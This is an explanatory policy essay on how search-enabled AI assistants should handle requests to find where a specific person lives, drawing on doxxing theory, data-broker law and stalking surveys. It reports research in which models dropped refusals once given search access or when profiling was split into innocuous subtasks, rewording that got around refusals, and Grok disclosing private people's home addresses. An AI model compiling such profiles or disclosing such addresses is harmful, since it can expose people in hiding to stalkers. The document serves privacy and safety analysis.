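# How AI assistants with search tools should handle requests to locate specific people

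## Why the wording of a request does not reveal its purpose

An AI assistant that can search the web may receive a message such as "Find the current address of Helen Marsh, who used to live in Leicester." That message could come from an old friend who lost touch with her, a process server who needs to deliver court papers to her, or a violent former partner she left Leicester to escape. None of them has to give a reason, and most people used to search boxes would not think of giving one.

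The message is a location request, which is a request to find out where a specific person lives, works or is, or how to reach them. The requester types it and reads the answer. The person sought takes no part in the conversation and will usually never learn of it. The assistant is a language model that can run searches and open web pages. Whoever writes the assistant's policy must decide how it should respond without knowing which of the three people is typing.

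### The people who ask

There are many ordinary reasons to look for someone. Friends and relatives want to reconnect. Adopted people and their birth parents look for each other. Executors look for heirs, who may not know that anyone has left them money. Process servers look for defendants, and creditors look for debtors. A sister who hasn't heard from her brother for a month wants to know that he is alive. Journalists need to reach witnesses and to give the people they are about to criticise a chance to reply.

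*Finding the Right Balance* (2026), by the American industry coalition CSPRA, makes the general case for access by listing everyday activities that it says depend on public records and data providers, including law enforcement, the payment of obligations and the protection of vulnerable people. The coalition is an interested party, and much of its list (buying a car, getting a job) involves checking somebody who has already come forward rather than finding somebody who has not.

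The harmful purposes include stalking, abuse that continues after a separation, harassment campaigns and political violence. People-search companies sell or show profiles of named individuals. In *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the American privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) writes that violent people have used these companies for decades to hunt down their victims, and that people who want to harm public servants have used them more recently.

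Requesters do not divide neatly into good and bad. A father may sincerely say he wants to reconnect with his adult daughter, while she feels pursued by him. A creditor with a valid claim may also be the debtor's former husband. Even a truthful statement of purpose can therefore leave open whether the person sought would be safe or would want the contact.

### Doxxing, public figures and private individuals

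Doxxing means publishing or passing on someone's identifying or location details without their consent, usually to expose them to harassment or harm. *Doxing* (Douglas, 2016), a philosophical analysis of the practice, defines it more narrowly as the intentional public release of personal information onto the internet by a third party. Under that definition, an assistant that gives Helen Marsh's address to one requester in a private conversation has not doxxed her. Sherman does apply the word to that case. The wider usage seems better here, since one dangerous reader may be enough to cause harm.

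Douglas distinguishes three kinds of doxxing by what the victim loses. Deanonymizing doxxing connects a pseudonym to a person, who loses anonymity. Delegitimizing doxxing reveals something discreditable about a person, who loses credibility. Targeting doxxing reveals where a person can be physically found, and that person loses obscurity. Douglas accepts that the first two can be justified where they expose wrongdoing of public interest and reveal no more than that requires. He rejects targeting because it deliberately increases the risk of physical harm. His argument is about publication that exposes someone to attack, so it is not by itself a reason to withhold an address from an old friend who wants to send a card.

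Douglas and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, disagree about how to classify telephone numbers, and the difference matters for an assistant. Douglas places them under deanonymizing, because a number does not lead anyone to the victim's home. eSafety counts them as targeting, because they allow someone to contact the victim. Both have a point. A number or an email address is enough for most friends who want to get in touch. It is much less useful to someone planning an assault, who could still use it to send threats.

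The fact that details were already public is no defence. Douglas's account of doxing includes facts that anyone could in principle find but that are scattered across sources or hard to access. He gives the example of the Nuremberg Files, a website begun in 1997 that listed American doctors who performed abortions, with details of their families. Some of the information, such as clinic addresses, was probably accessible before, but the site's makers used it for targeting by presenting it in a way that promoted harassment. The same caution applies to open-source investigation, often called OSINT (short for "open-source intelligence"), which is research that uses only publicly available sources. Reporters work this way and stalkers can too, so the term does not reveal a request's purpose.

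A private individual holds no public role that would justify publishing details about them, and a public figure's role justifies publishing only the details that bear on it. Douglas borrows a test from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that the public has a legitimate interest in matters that might affect its welfare, but that reports that merely satisfy curiosity must take account of the privacy of those affected. Voters have good reason to want a legislator's voting record, but they learn little about her work from her street address unless the dispute is over whether she lives in the district she represents. Even *Doxing as Audience Vigilantism against Hate Speech*, which defends doxxing people who practise hate speech, does not extend that defence to every kind of identifying detail. So a policy that only sorts names into public and private will mishandle home addresses, which is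 where politicians and judges are most exposed.

### What changes when an address travels

Requesters who meet resistance may reply that an address is public anyway. The most developed answer is contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting the information came from. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used it to argue that surveillance can violate a right to privacy even in public. The theory does not equate privacy with secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says that gathering or sharing information about others is not wrong in itself, only when the flow is inappropriate.

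Judging a flow of information requires specifying five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or a legal requirement. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies the theory to AI companies that report users to the authorities. It concludes that changing even one parameter creates a different flow, which must be justified afresh.

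Helen Marsh's home address can take part in at least three flows.

| Parameter | Among neighbours | From a property register | From an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Helen Marsh, or someone on her street | A public office | The assistant, using pages that others published |
| Recipient | People who live nearby | A buyer, a lender or another applicant | A stranger who may be anywhere |
| Subject | Helen Marsh as a neighbour | Helen Marsh as an owner | Helen Marsh as the person sought |
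| Type of information | Where she lives | Who owns a given property | Where a given person lives now |
| Transmission principle | Everyday acquaintance | A legal duty to record ownership, with access under the office's rules | On demand, with no reason given and no notice to her |

The street and house number are the same in all three columns, but almost everything else differs. Even the type of information differs slightly, because a buyer has a property and wants to know who owns it, while the requester has a person's name and wants their address. Sherman explains that somebody who wanted a paper record had to know roughly where the person lived, go to a government building, complete the required steps and perhaps wait, whereas a broker's online profile can usually be found from anywhere with a name and an approximate age.

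Nissenbaum also compares being seen by a passer-by with being watched through a video camera in the street. People who object to the camera are often told that any passer-by could see them, but they can see the passer-by and cannot see whoever is watching the screen. Similarly, a man who asks around on Helen Marsh's street is seen by people who might warn her, but nobody who knows her sees him if he asks an assistant.

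Some evidence suggests that ordinary people judge by these parameters. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, whose summary appears in FPF's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), asked respondents to rate scenarios that systematically varied the recipient, the subject and the immediate source. The scenarios involved facts that governments commonly hold in public records, such as property ownership. Respondents rejected every scenario in which the immediate source was a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship), although they could have found the same facts in public records. Ease of access did not decide their judgments either. Respondents under 35 were more critical than older ones of using brokers and online government records instead of asking the person directly. The survey predates today's assistants, and it is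 an open question whether people would see an assistant as something like a broker or a helpful librarian.

That question is also where the theory is weakest. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis describes how its adherents assess a new technology. They look for an older setting that resembles it and compare the flow of information with that setting's norms. If the flow departs from those norms, they treat it as suspect, then ask whether it still serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. A location request could resemble several older settings. A telephone directory gave out addresses to anyone, a mutual friend would more likely offer to pass on a message, and a careful private investigator would want to know who the client was. Each comparison yields a different policy, and the company that runs the assistant can choose among them. Diamantis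 fears that well-funded companies would exploit this looseness in court.

He also cites work by Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on general norms can miss the particular needs of vulnerable people. For example, a disclosure that wouldn't bother most people could get a person in hiding killed. The five parameters are still a good way to identify what an assistant changes when it answers, but they can't determine on their own whether it should answer.

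### Two kinds of error

A policy can fail through harmful disclosure, when the assistant's answer helps a dangerous requester reach the person they are looking for, or through false refusal, when the assistant turns down a request it could have met without wronging anyone.

Disclosing a person's location can harm them. *Brokering Safety* describes a woman it calls Ella, who gave up the internet, moved to another city and changed her name, telephone number and career, but her stalker kept finding her. Checking for her own data and removing it became part of her daily life. Once an address has been disclosed, the only sure remedy is to move again.

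Refusing a legitimate request harms the requester first. An adopted woman may not find her mother before her mother dies, and a small creditor may be unable to serve a claim. The refusal can also harm the person sought, such as an heir who loses an inheritance or a man who has hoped for years that his brother would call. Companies are likely to hear more about these refusals than about searches that helped someone do harm, because a refused requester can complain, while a victim will seldom know which search was used to find her.

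An assistant that judges a request only by its wording must treat everyone who uses that wording alike. Let p be the proportion of them who are dangerous, H the average harm from answering a dangerous requester, and B the average loss from refusing a harmless one. Answering everyone causes an average harm of pH per request and refusing everyone causes an average loss of (1 − p)B, so answering does less damage only if p is below B/(B + H). If H is 999 times B, that threshold is one in a thousand. These quantities are hard to estimate, and some people will object to measuring a lost life and a missed reunion in the same units at all. But the calculation shows that answering everyone can do more damage than refusing everyone even if most people who ask are harmless, as may well be the case.

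H and B should both include only the difference that the assistant makes. People-search profiles can cost as little as $0.95 each, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, and a determined stalker can buy one. This weakens the case for refusing, but it also weakens the case for answering, since the old friend can buy the same profile. Sherman replies that every step an assistant removes makes the search easier for a violent person, and how much easier depends on how much work the assistant takes over.

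### How an assistant differs from a search engine

An assistant interprets the request, whereas a traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to go through. Given "the woman who taught me piano in Leicester in the nineties", the assistant can work out what facts would identify her and look for those.

An assistant with search tools also combines what it finds, which is called aggregation. An employer's newsletter, a race result and a photograph of a street may each be harmless, but together they can show where someone lives. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this from minimal starting information in ten minutes for under three dollars. They report factual accuracy above 90 per cent, so some details can still be wrong, and a wrong address sends the requester to somebody else's house.

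An assistant can also persist through many searches, using each result to choose the next, long after a casual human searcher would have given up. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe a ChatGPT research tool that found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. They acknowledge that such tools have legitimate uses but warn that they also let people without technical skill cyberstalk and dox others. Few papers study the aggregation of public facts about a person. Of 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading machine learning, language and security conferences between 2016 and 2025, Mireshghallah and Li classed 0.2 per cent, or about three papers, as dealing with it.

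Finally, an assistant can ask a question before it acts. In January 2026 Sherman asked four chatbots (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI) for "someone's home address", with no other details. All four declined at first, and ChatGPT invited him to explain his goal so that it could help more safely. When he asked where else he might look, Gemini and ChatGPT described the kinds of places that hold addresses, and Gemini named particular people-search companies. Developers have since replaced those models, and Sherman named nobody for the chatbots to find. He also recounts a test in which reporters at the technology site Futurism gave the chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and received correct current home addresses for at least ten.

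Asking why the requester wants to find someone gives the assistant information that the original request lacked. The requester can lie, though, and Helen Marsh's former partner has more reason than her old friend to prepare a convincing story.

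## Where the information comes from and how cheaply it can be assembled

An assistant can pass on only what somebody has already published or put on sale. An American's home address often comes from a people-search company's profile, much of which the company built from government records.

### How a people-search profile is made

*Publicly Available Data*, guidance from California's health agency (CHHS) on how outsiders might recognise people in its datasets, lists common sources of personal information: real estate and marriage records, court documents, licensing databases for doctors, nurses, contractors and lawyers, news reports, and databases that brokers sell. The state's public birth index gives each person's full name, sex, and date and place of birth.

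Background Alert, a Californian people-search site, lets customers search such registers by entering a first name, a last name and a state. According to the *Stipulated Final Order*, the company's settlement with the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), the site searches records of births, deaths, arrests, marriages, divorces and professional licences, as well as sex offender registries. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the company drew on billions of public records and also inferred who "may somehow be associated with" the person. Those associates matter in a location request because a woman who has kept her own address off every register might still be found through her mother's.

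Registers have gaps. A deed names the owner of a house but not the tenant, and an old court file may give an address that the defendant left years ago. Voter rolls include tenants, but American states differ on who may obtain the rolls and for what purpose. In Britain anyone can buy the open version of the electoral register, but voters can opt out of it.

Commercial data fills many of these gaps. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) uses invented companies to explain what brokers must declare to the state. One keeps names, home addresses, telephone numbers and email addresses, which it sells to retailers as leads. Another puts code in other firms' phone apps, collects users' locations and works out which shops they were near. The agency warns that real brokers' data can include dates of birth, driving licence numbers and home addresses. Brokers must now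 also declare whether they shared data with developers of generative AI in the past year.

The company then has to decide which records describe the same person, and a name is often not enough. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), a guide to California's deletion platform, says that even a broker may be unable to identify someone's record from a first and last name, so the platform also asks for telephone numbers and email addresses. Buyers cannot easily spot mistakes made at this stage. If a company merges the records of two women called Helen Marsh, the profile may give one woman's age and relatives with the other's address.

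The finished profile can cost less than a dollar, according to Lawfare's figures. The three items that Background Alert's customers enter identify the person sought, but not the buyer or the buyer's reason. American law requires companies that sell reports for hiring, lending or renting decisions to check that the buyer has a permitted purpose, but people-search companies usually avoid that duty by telling customers not to use their reports for such decisions.

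### One county and the whole country

Much of this information was public long before the internet. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists wanted the criminal record that the FBI had compiled on one man. The events in such a record are mostly public somewhere, in the files of local courts and police stations. The US Supreme Court still let the FBI withhold the compilation, because having to search courthouses and county archives around the country is very different from having a computerised summary in one place. Lawyers call the protection that scattered records give "practical obscurity". The ruling concerned only what a federal agency must release under freedom of information law, so it does not stop a company from compiling and selling its own summary.

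The difference Sherman describes between paper records and online profiles is greatest when the person sought has moved away. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a man searching paper records for a woman has to guess which county she moved to, and guess again if he is wrong, whereas a nationwide index of names needs only one search. His extra work is an example of friction, meaning any step that makes a search slower, more expensive or more accountable without forbidding it. The county system gave people in hiding some protection, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

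Some registers deliberately keep this friction. HM Land Registry, which records who owns property in England and Wales, will sell anyone the entry for a property they can identify, but it restricts searches by an owner's name to people who can show a suitable interest, such as executors and trustees in bankruptcy. Helen Marsh's former partner therefore cannot find her address there by searching for her name. This seems a better model for an assistant than treating every fact as either public or private, because it keeps the register open and restricts only the riskier search, from a name to an address.

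### California's Delete Act and its deletion platform

A 2019 California law requires data brokers to register. Tom Kemp, CalPrivacy's outgoing executive director, told Vermont legislators in *California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)* (2026) that California also counts a company as a broker if it deals with someone directly but sells information about them that it got elsewhere. The Delete Act, which became law in October 2023, ordered CalPrivacy to build a system that lets people tell all registered brokers at once to delete their data.

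That system, DROP, opened to the public on 1 January 2026. A Californian proves residence, enters at least a name, date of birth and ZIP code, and submits a single request. Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August. According to the timeline in CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, every broker in the system was expected to have finished a first cycle by November.

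DROP does this without giving brokers a new list of names. It converts each identifier into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), brokers download the hashes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches. CalPrivacy's regulations, *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, require brokers to standardize their records first, with names in lower case, punctuation removed and dates of birth written as eight digits. A broker that finds a match must delete the person's data and the inferences it has drawn, unless an exemption applies. It must collect new requests at least every 45 days and keep the person's data out of its systems if it acquires them again.

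Matching by hash is exact, whereas a company that builds profiles can accept a near match. A misspelt surname produces a different hash, so a broker could report "record not found" for someone whose address it holds. Users can improve their chances of a match by adding former names, other ZIP codes and more email addresses. Delay is also a problem for anyone in danger. If a woman files a request on the day she leaves home, it may be weeks before every broker has acted on it. The platform serves only California residents, so someone who leaves the state for good to escape a violent partner cannot file a new request.

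About 325,000 people had signed up for DROP by July 2026 and 550,000 by early October. Smalley (2026) reported in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that the total had passed 600,000 by 24 November, which is still less than 2 per cent of Californians. In October, when the register held over 650 brokers, CalPrivacy said that 99 per cent of users had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 per cent by 100 or more. By late November the average was over 200 deletions per user, which implies more than 120 million in all.

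Those figures come from the brokers' own reports. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, an article for the app maker Sirveil, notes that the agency's November announcement does not explain how it counts a deletion. A deletion might remove a home address from a people-search site or an advertising profile that would be no use to a stalker, and the total does not distinguish between them. Independent checks have barely begun. Reporters at The Markup appealed for volunteers to test whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026), and compulsory audits do not start until 2028.

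Kemp lists fines of $200 a day for failing to register and $200 a day for each deletion request a broker fails to honour. A broker that held data on 10,000 DROP users and deleted none of it could owe $2 million a day. Actual penalties for late registration have been much smaller. A Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. *California Privacy Protection Agency Ramps Up Data Broker Oversight* reports that Background Alert, which faced a $50,000 fine for registering 250 days late, agreed instead to stop operating as a data broker until 2028. By August 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) had brought more than a dozen further actions against unregistered brokers. That month it announced its first case under both the Delete Act and the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law.

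The general law is also about to become stricter. An ordinary business may currently refuse to delete information it obtained from a third party. SB 923, which the governor signed in September 2026, removes that exception from 1 January 2027, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

### What the exemption for public information leaves online

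Neither law makes a broker delete everything it holds. CalPrivacy's *How DROP works* lists "publicly available data" among the things DROP will not remove. The phrase covers more than government records. California's privacy law also exempts information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. LegiScan's *CA SB435* describes a further part of the definition, which covers information that the subject shared with someone without restricting the audience and that person then made available. If a woman tells a friend about her new flat and the friend posts the news, the post may count as publicly available. The amended SB 435 would delete that part of the definition but keep the exemption for government records.

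Coblentz, a law firm, stresses that DROP changes how people submit deletion requests but not the limits of the right to deletion. Cloudwards' *California Launches DROP, a Free Data Broker Information Deletion Platform for Residents* lists property, vehicle and voting records among its examples of exempt data. This exemption benefits people-search companies more than many other brokers, because an address copied from a deed is a public record and an advertising firm's guess about what someone will buy is not. DROP could therefore remove most of a homeowner's advertising profile while leaving her street address on sale.

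The exemption also has limits. In the Background Alert case, the agency accepted that the underlying public records were not normally personal information under California law, but it treated the company's inferences from them as personal information. The Record quotes the agency's concern about aggregation, or what someone can learn by combining "seemingly innocuous data points". A broker might have to delete its guess that a woman is staying with her sister but could keep the deed that gives the sister's address, so the deletion would protect the woman only until someone else made the same guess.

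There are good reasons to exempt public records from deletion requests. A right to erase lawful copies of court judgments would help fraudsters as well as people in hiding, and American courts strongly protect the publication of lawfully obtained public records. But because of the exemption, an assistant cannot tell from a listing whether the person minds being found. Someone whose address still appears on a people-search site may have asked the company to delete it and been told that the record was exempt.

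### Brokers missing from the registers

A deletion request reaches only the companies on California's register. In April 2025 two American advocacy groups, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the registers of the four states that then required brokers to register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* identified 750 groups of companies, many of which had registered in one state but not another. Of these, 291 were absent from California's register, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's.

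Some of the missing companies may not have broken the law, because the four states define a broker differently and a company may do business in one state but not another. The groups therefore asked regulators to investigate. The comparison also leaves out any broker that hasn't registered in any state. California's register has changed since then and listed over 650 brokers in October 2026, but only a new comparison would show how many of the missing companies have joined. The agency has also caught brokers entering incorrect information in the register about the data they collect, and it fines them $200 a day whether or not they meant to mislead.

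### Federal proposals and European law

Two attempts to set national rules for brokers have failed in the United States. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating many brokers as credit reporting agencies, which would have let them sell certain personal details only to buyers with a permitted purpose. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025. The American Privacy Rights Act, which would have created a national register of brokers, expired at the end of the 2023–2025 Congress without a floor vote in either house. National legislation could also weaken the strongest state laws by overriding them, and Smalley reports that CalPrivacy, under Kemp, lobbied against such preemption.

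In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and it has no general exemption for information that is already public. A company that copies an address from a public register needs a legal basis for using it. In most cases it must also tell the person, usually within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort. The person may object or ask for erasure, and the company must then stop using the address unless it can show compelling grounds or another exception applies. Britain kept broadly the same rules after it left the European Union.

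The GDPR's definition of personal data includes information about people who can be identified indirectly. Chen and colleagues are therefore unfair to it when they complain that both the GDPR and Californian law tie privacy to explicit identifiers, and so fail to deal with facts that AI infers. The EU's highest court also addressed aggregation in the 2014 *Google Spain* case, in which a man objected that a search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay debts. The court held that a search engine can be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the notices lawfully. It reasoned partly that a search by name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life that they could hardly have put together otherwise.

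Practice still varies within Europe. Sweden has long allowed people-search sites to rely on its constitutional protections for publishers, and home addresses there are easy to find. An assistant that works in several countries cannot assume that people-search sites operate under the same laws everywhere.

### What an AI agent adds

Even a perfect deletion system for brokers would leave an employer's newsletter and a running club's results page online, where an AI agent can read them. Chen and colleagues, whose experiment appeared in May 2026, sort what such an agent can learn into three tiers. Direct identifiable information is stated outright on a page, such as a name, an email address or a telephone number. Contextually inferred information is implied by a single text. In their example, a model can infer that a blogger lives in Melbourne and is about 45 to 50 years old from a post that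 mentions a "hook turn" on the way to work and a television series the blogger watched after school. Aggregated mosaic information appears in no single source and emerges only when several are combined.

Sixty people rated how invasive each tier was. They rated aggregated information as significantly more invasive than information inferred from one text, but disagreed widely about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all. California's exemption depends on whether each individual record was public, so it does little to address the aggregated information that participants found most invasive.

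IcebergExplorer is an agent meant to let people audit their own exposure. It starts with a person's full name and main affiliation and works in rounds. In each round, a language model selects promising material, checks that it concerns the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes entries in a running list of facts. The agent then draws conclusions from the whole list and uses the gaps to guide the next round. It reads photographs as well as text. Earlier research on this threat dealt mostly with basic identifiers such as names and email addresses.

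Chen and colleagues tested it on 30 consenting researchers, all first authors at a computer science conference, and compared it with human experts. They then ran it on 30 volunteers from a wider range of occupations, who checked the results themselves.

| Who or what searched | Time per person | Facts per person | Facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |
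| Agent with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 101 | 79% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1, on the volunteers | 6 minutes | 68 | 92% |

The paper's headline figures for accuracy, time and cost come from different set-ups. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes on average. The runs that took under ten minutes and were over 90 per cent accurate used GPT-4o, or GPT-4.1 with the volunteers. The difference hardly matters for policy, because waiting 21 minutes for unattended work wouldn't stop anyone.

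At 93 per cent accuracy, a list of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and GPT-4.1's list in the first test contained about 21 false ones. The human experts found far fewer facts but made no mistakes. A requester who receives a long, mostly correct profile has good reason to trust the false facts too.

The agent found mostly achievements, career history and traces of online activity, so these numbers also don't measure how often it can find people's homes. The team chose the researchers because they have unusually large public records, and none of the 60 people was described as being in hiding. In one case, however, the agent worked out a volunteer's weekly travel routine and the location of the family home from public posts about a hobby, even though no single post revealed them. The volunteer confirmed that both were right and was deeply shocked.

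Three-quarters of the volunteers discovered information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said it was beyond their control. They had somewhat more control than they thought, because the team used the audit reports to help them send erasure requests to websites, which led to the removal of original pages and copies. But Chen and colleagues also describe incidents in which AI services kept showing personal details, including telephone numbers, after people had deleted the posts that contained them.

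### Refusals and defences

The same experiment recorded how often models declined to answer. The models are now old, but the pattern is informative.

| Model | No web search | With web search | The developer's own research agent | Inside IcebergExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | not tested | 30% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
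| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

Every model that refused without web search stopped refusing once it had search access. Chen and colleagues conclude that commercial models lack a safeguard for such requests. Part of the drop may have another cause, since a model without search has almost no information about an ordinary researcher and may sometimes have declined because it lacked the information requested. Refusals of that kind would still not protect anyone, because they would stop as soon as the model had something to disclose.

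Google's Gemini research agent refused all 30 requests, while the same model inside IcebergExplorer refused about one in 30. The difference must come from how the surrounding software presented the work. A direct request to profile a named person is easy to recognise, but the purpose is harder to see when the software only asks the model to judge whether a paragraph is relevant.

This probably explains why the proposed defences did so badly. The team gave the models a standing instruction to refuse tasks that threaten privacy and tested it at four stages of the agent's work. It blocked nothing, except that GPT-4o failed to complete 6.88 per cent of attempts at the stage where the agent draws conclusions. The team also tested a defence for individuals, who can add text to their own web pages to divert or mislead an agent, but it worked in at most 0.23 per cent of trials. For publishers, the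 paper recommends removing hidden data from files, linking fewer of a person's accounts and using initials instead of full names where possible, but it did not measure how much these steps would help. They are at least applied before any agent reads the information, so they do not depend on a model recognising the larger task it is part of.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

An agent can also start with anonymous writing and try to identify the writer. That threatens people who have moved and changed their names but still want to talk to others online. In February 2026, researchers reported several tests of large-scale deanonymization.

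One test used accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, whose owners had openly linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the details that directly identified each owner and asked language models to find the matching LinkedIn profile. The models matched most accounts correctly and made few false matches. In two other tests, the researchers split Reddit users' histories, either by date or by the communities they posted in, and asked the models to pair the halves. The models did much better than older statistical methods that compare patterns of activity, and the models' performance fell only gradually as the number of candidates rose into the tens of thousands.

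The researchers knew the correct answers in these tests because they had hidden them themselves, and the people in the tests had not been trying to stay anonymous. A third kind of test was closer to real use. It drew on interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The researchers' agent identified 9 of the 125 interviewees, or about 7 per cent, and the researchers had to check those names by hand because no list of correct answers exists. The gap between "most" and 7 per cent suggests that removing details still helps, though the tasks also differ in other ways. But the agent started with only the interviews, whereas a former partner would know a great deal about the person he was looking for.

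The researchers think platforms can do most in the short term by limiting bulk access to users' posts and detecting automated copying. They expect less from refusals and monitoring by AI companies, because summarising a profile or ranking a list of candidates looks like ordinary use. Some agents refused to help them, but small changes in wording got around the refusals. Neither refusals nor monitoring will stop someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it on a private computer.

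## What stalking research says about the risk

National surveys of stalking victims are the best evidence on who stalks whom, and they give some idea of how many people are in Helen Marsh's position and who is likely to be looking for them. The surveys do not measure the use of AI assistants, and the most detailed American data date from 2019, before today's assistants existed.

### How the surveys define and count stalking

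The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) counts people as stalking victims if they experienced repeated unwanted behaviour that made them fear for their own or someone else's safety, or caused them substantial emotional distress. "Repeated" means the same behaviour more than once, or two different behaviours once each. People who were not afraid also count if the stalker attacked or threatened them or someone close to them, or damaged property, because those acts would frighten a reasonable person. The questionnaire covers six traditional behaviours, such as following someone or waiting for them at home, and six that use technology, such as sending unwanted messages.

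The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts stalking by a partner only if it happened more than once and left the victim afraid or concerned for someone's safety. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) defines stalking as two or more incidents that cause distress, fear or alarm.

None of these definitions requires the stalker to mean any harm. A man who keeps appearing at his former wife's workplace to win her back is stalking her if he frightens her. One unwelcome letter from an old friend is not stalking under any of the definitions, and neither is a single request for someone's location, though the answer may make stalking possible.

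The Bureau of Justice Statistics asks people already taking part in its national crime survey about stalking, and its *Supplemental Victimization Survey (SVS)* page lists collections in 2006, 2016 and 2019. The Justice Department's Office on Violence Against Women (2022) sent the 2019 results to Congress. CDC's survey is about violence and health rather than crime. Its *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025) covers stalking by anyone, while Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, report on violence by partners. For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (2024) gives the fuller account of victims, and its July 2026 bulletin gives a newer total.

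| | BJS, United States | CDC, United States | ONS, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July to December 2019 | September 2023 to September 2024 | Year to March 2025 for the total, year to March 2024 for the rest |
| Who answered | About 105,000 people aged 16 or over | 15,609 adults | People aged 16 or over |
| Victims in the past year | 1.3% (3.4 million) | Stalking by a partner only: 2.4% of women, 1.4% of men | 2.9% (1.4 million) |
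| Victims at any time | Not asked | 22.5% of women, 9.7% of men | 20.2% of women, 8.7% of men |
| Stalking by a current or former partner | 25% of the past year's victims | 12.2% of all women and 4.2% of all men, at any time | 21% of the past year's victims |

The lifetime figures from the two countries are close, but the American figures for a single year are hard to reconcile. CDC estimates that partners stalked 2.4 per cent of women, which is more than the 1.8 per cent BJS counted as victims of any stalker. The definitions and years differ, and some people may not mention a former husband's behaviour in a survey about crime, such as BJS's. CDC's response rate was also only 16.5 per cent, against about 52 per cent for BJS once all stages of non-response are included. The people who answered CDC's questions may therefore have been unusual, although CDC tried to reduce that problem by following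 up some who had not replied.

Women reported stalking about twice as often as men in the BJS survey, but nearly three in ten victims were men. A policy designed only to protect women hiding from men will miss many of the people at risk.

In 2019, 80 per cent of American stalking victims said the stalker had used technology. Much of this was unwanted calls, texts and online messages, which a stalker can send without knowing where the victim is. But about a quarter of all victims said the stalker had monitored them through social media, and about one in nine said the stalker had tracked them with an electronic device or app. In England and Wales, 42 per cent of victims said the stalker had used online methods.

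It is harder to say how many victims move home. American victim organisations often put it at one in seven. That figure appears to come from BJS's 2006 survey, which covered adults and seven kinds of behaviour (Baum, Catalano and colleagues, 2009, *Stalking Victimization in the United States*). BJS has since redesigned its questions and warns against comparing the 2006 estimates with later ones. Its 2019 report gives no figure for moving, but says that 27 per cent of victims changed personal information to protect themselves. One in seven is therefore a rough and dated estimate. A current figure would be useful because a stalker needs a new address to find a victim who has moved.

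### When the requester already knows the person

Most stalking victims know their stalker. In the BJS survey, 67 per cent did, 18 per cent said the stalker was a stranger, and 14 per cent could not say. Former partners accounted for 19 per cent and current partners for 6 per cent. Former partners matter more here because a current partner seldom needs an assistant to find out where the victim lives. On these figures, former partners stalked about 650,000 people in the United States in a year.

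CDC's figures suggest a larger role for partners. Dividing its estimate for partners by its estimate for all stalkers implies that about half of the women who had ever been stalked had been stalked by a partner. A victim's stalkers are more likely to include a partner over a lifetime than in a single year. For an earlier round of the survey, *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Smith, Basile and Kresnow, 2022) reported that 43 per cent of female victims named a current or former partner when asked about their lifetimes, and 36 per cent when asked about the past year. Estimates for a single year range from about a fifth of all victims in England and Wales to over a third of female victims in the United States.

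Suppose a requester gives the assistant Helen Marsh's date of birth, maiden name, childhood street and first dog's name. He probably knows her, but that doesn't show she would be safe if he found her. Her former partner knows all these details too, and may know more about her than an old friend does.

Treating a shared history as a warning sign would also be wrong. The surveys measure how many stalking victims knew their stalker, not how many people who look for someone they know are stalkers. Most harmless requests about private individuals probably also come from people who knew them, such as old friends, cousins and former colleagues, so a shared history does little to distinguish stalkers from harmless requesters.

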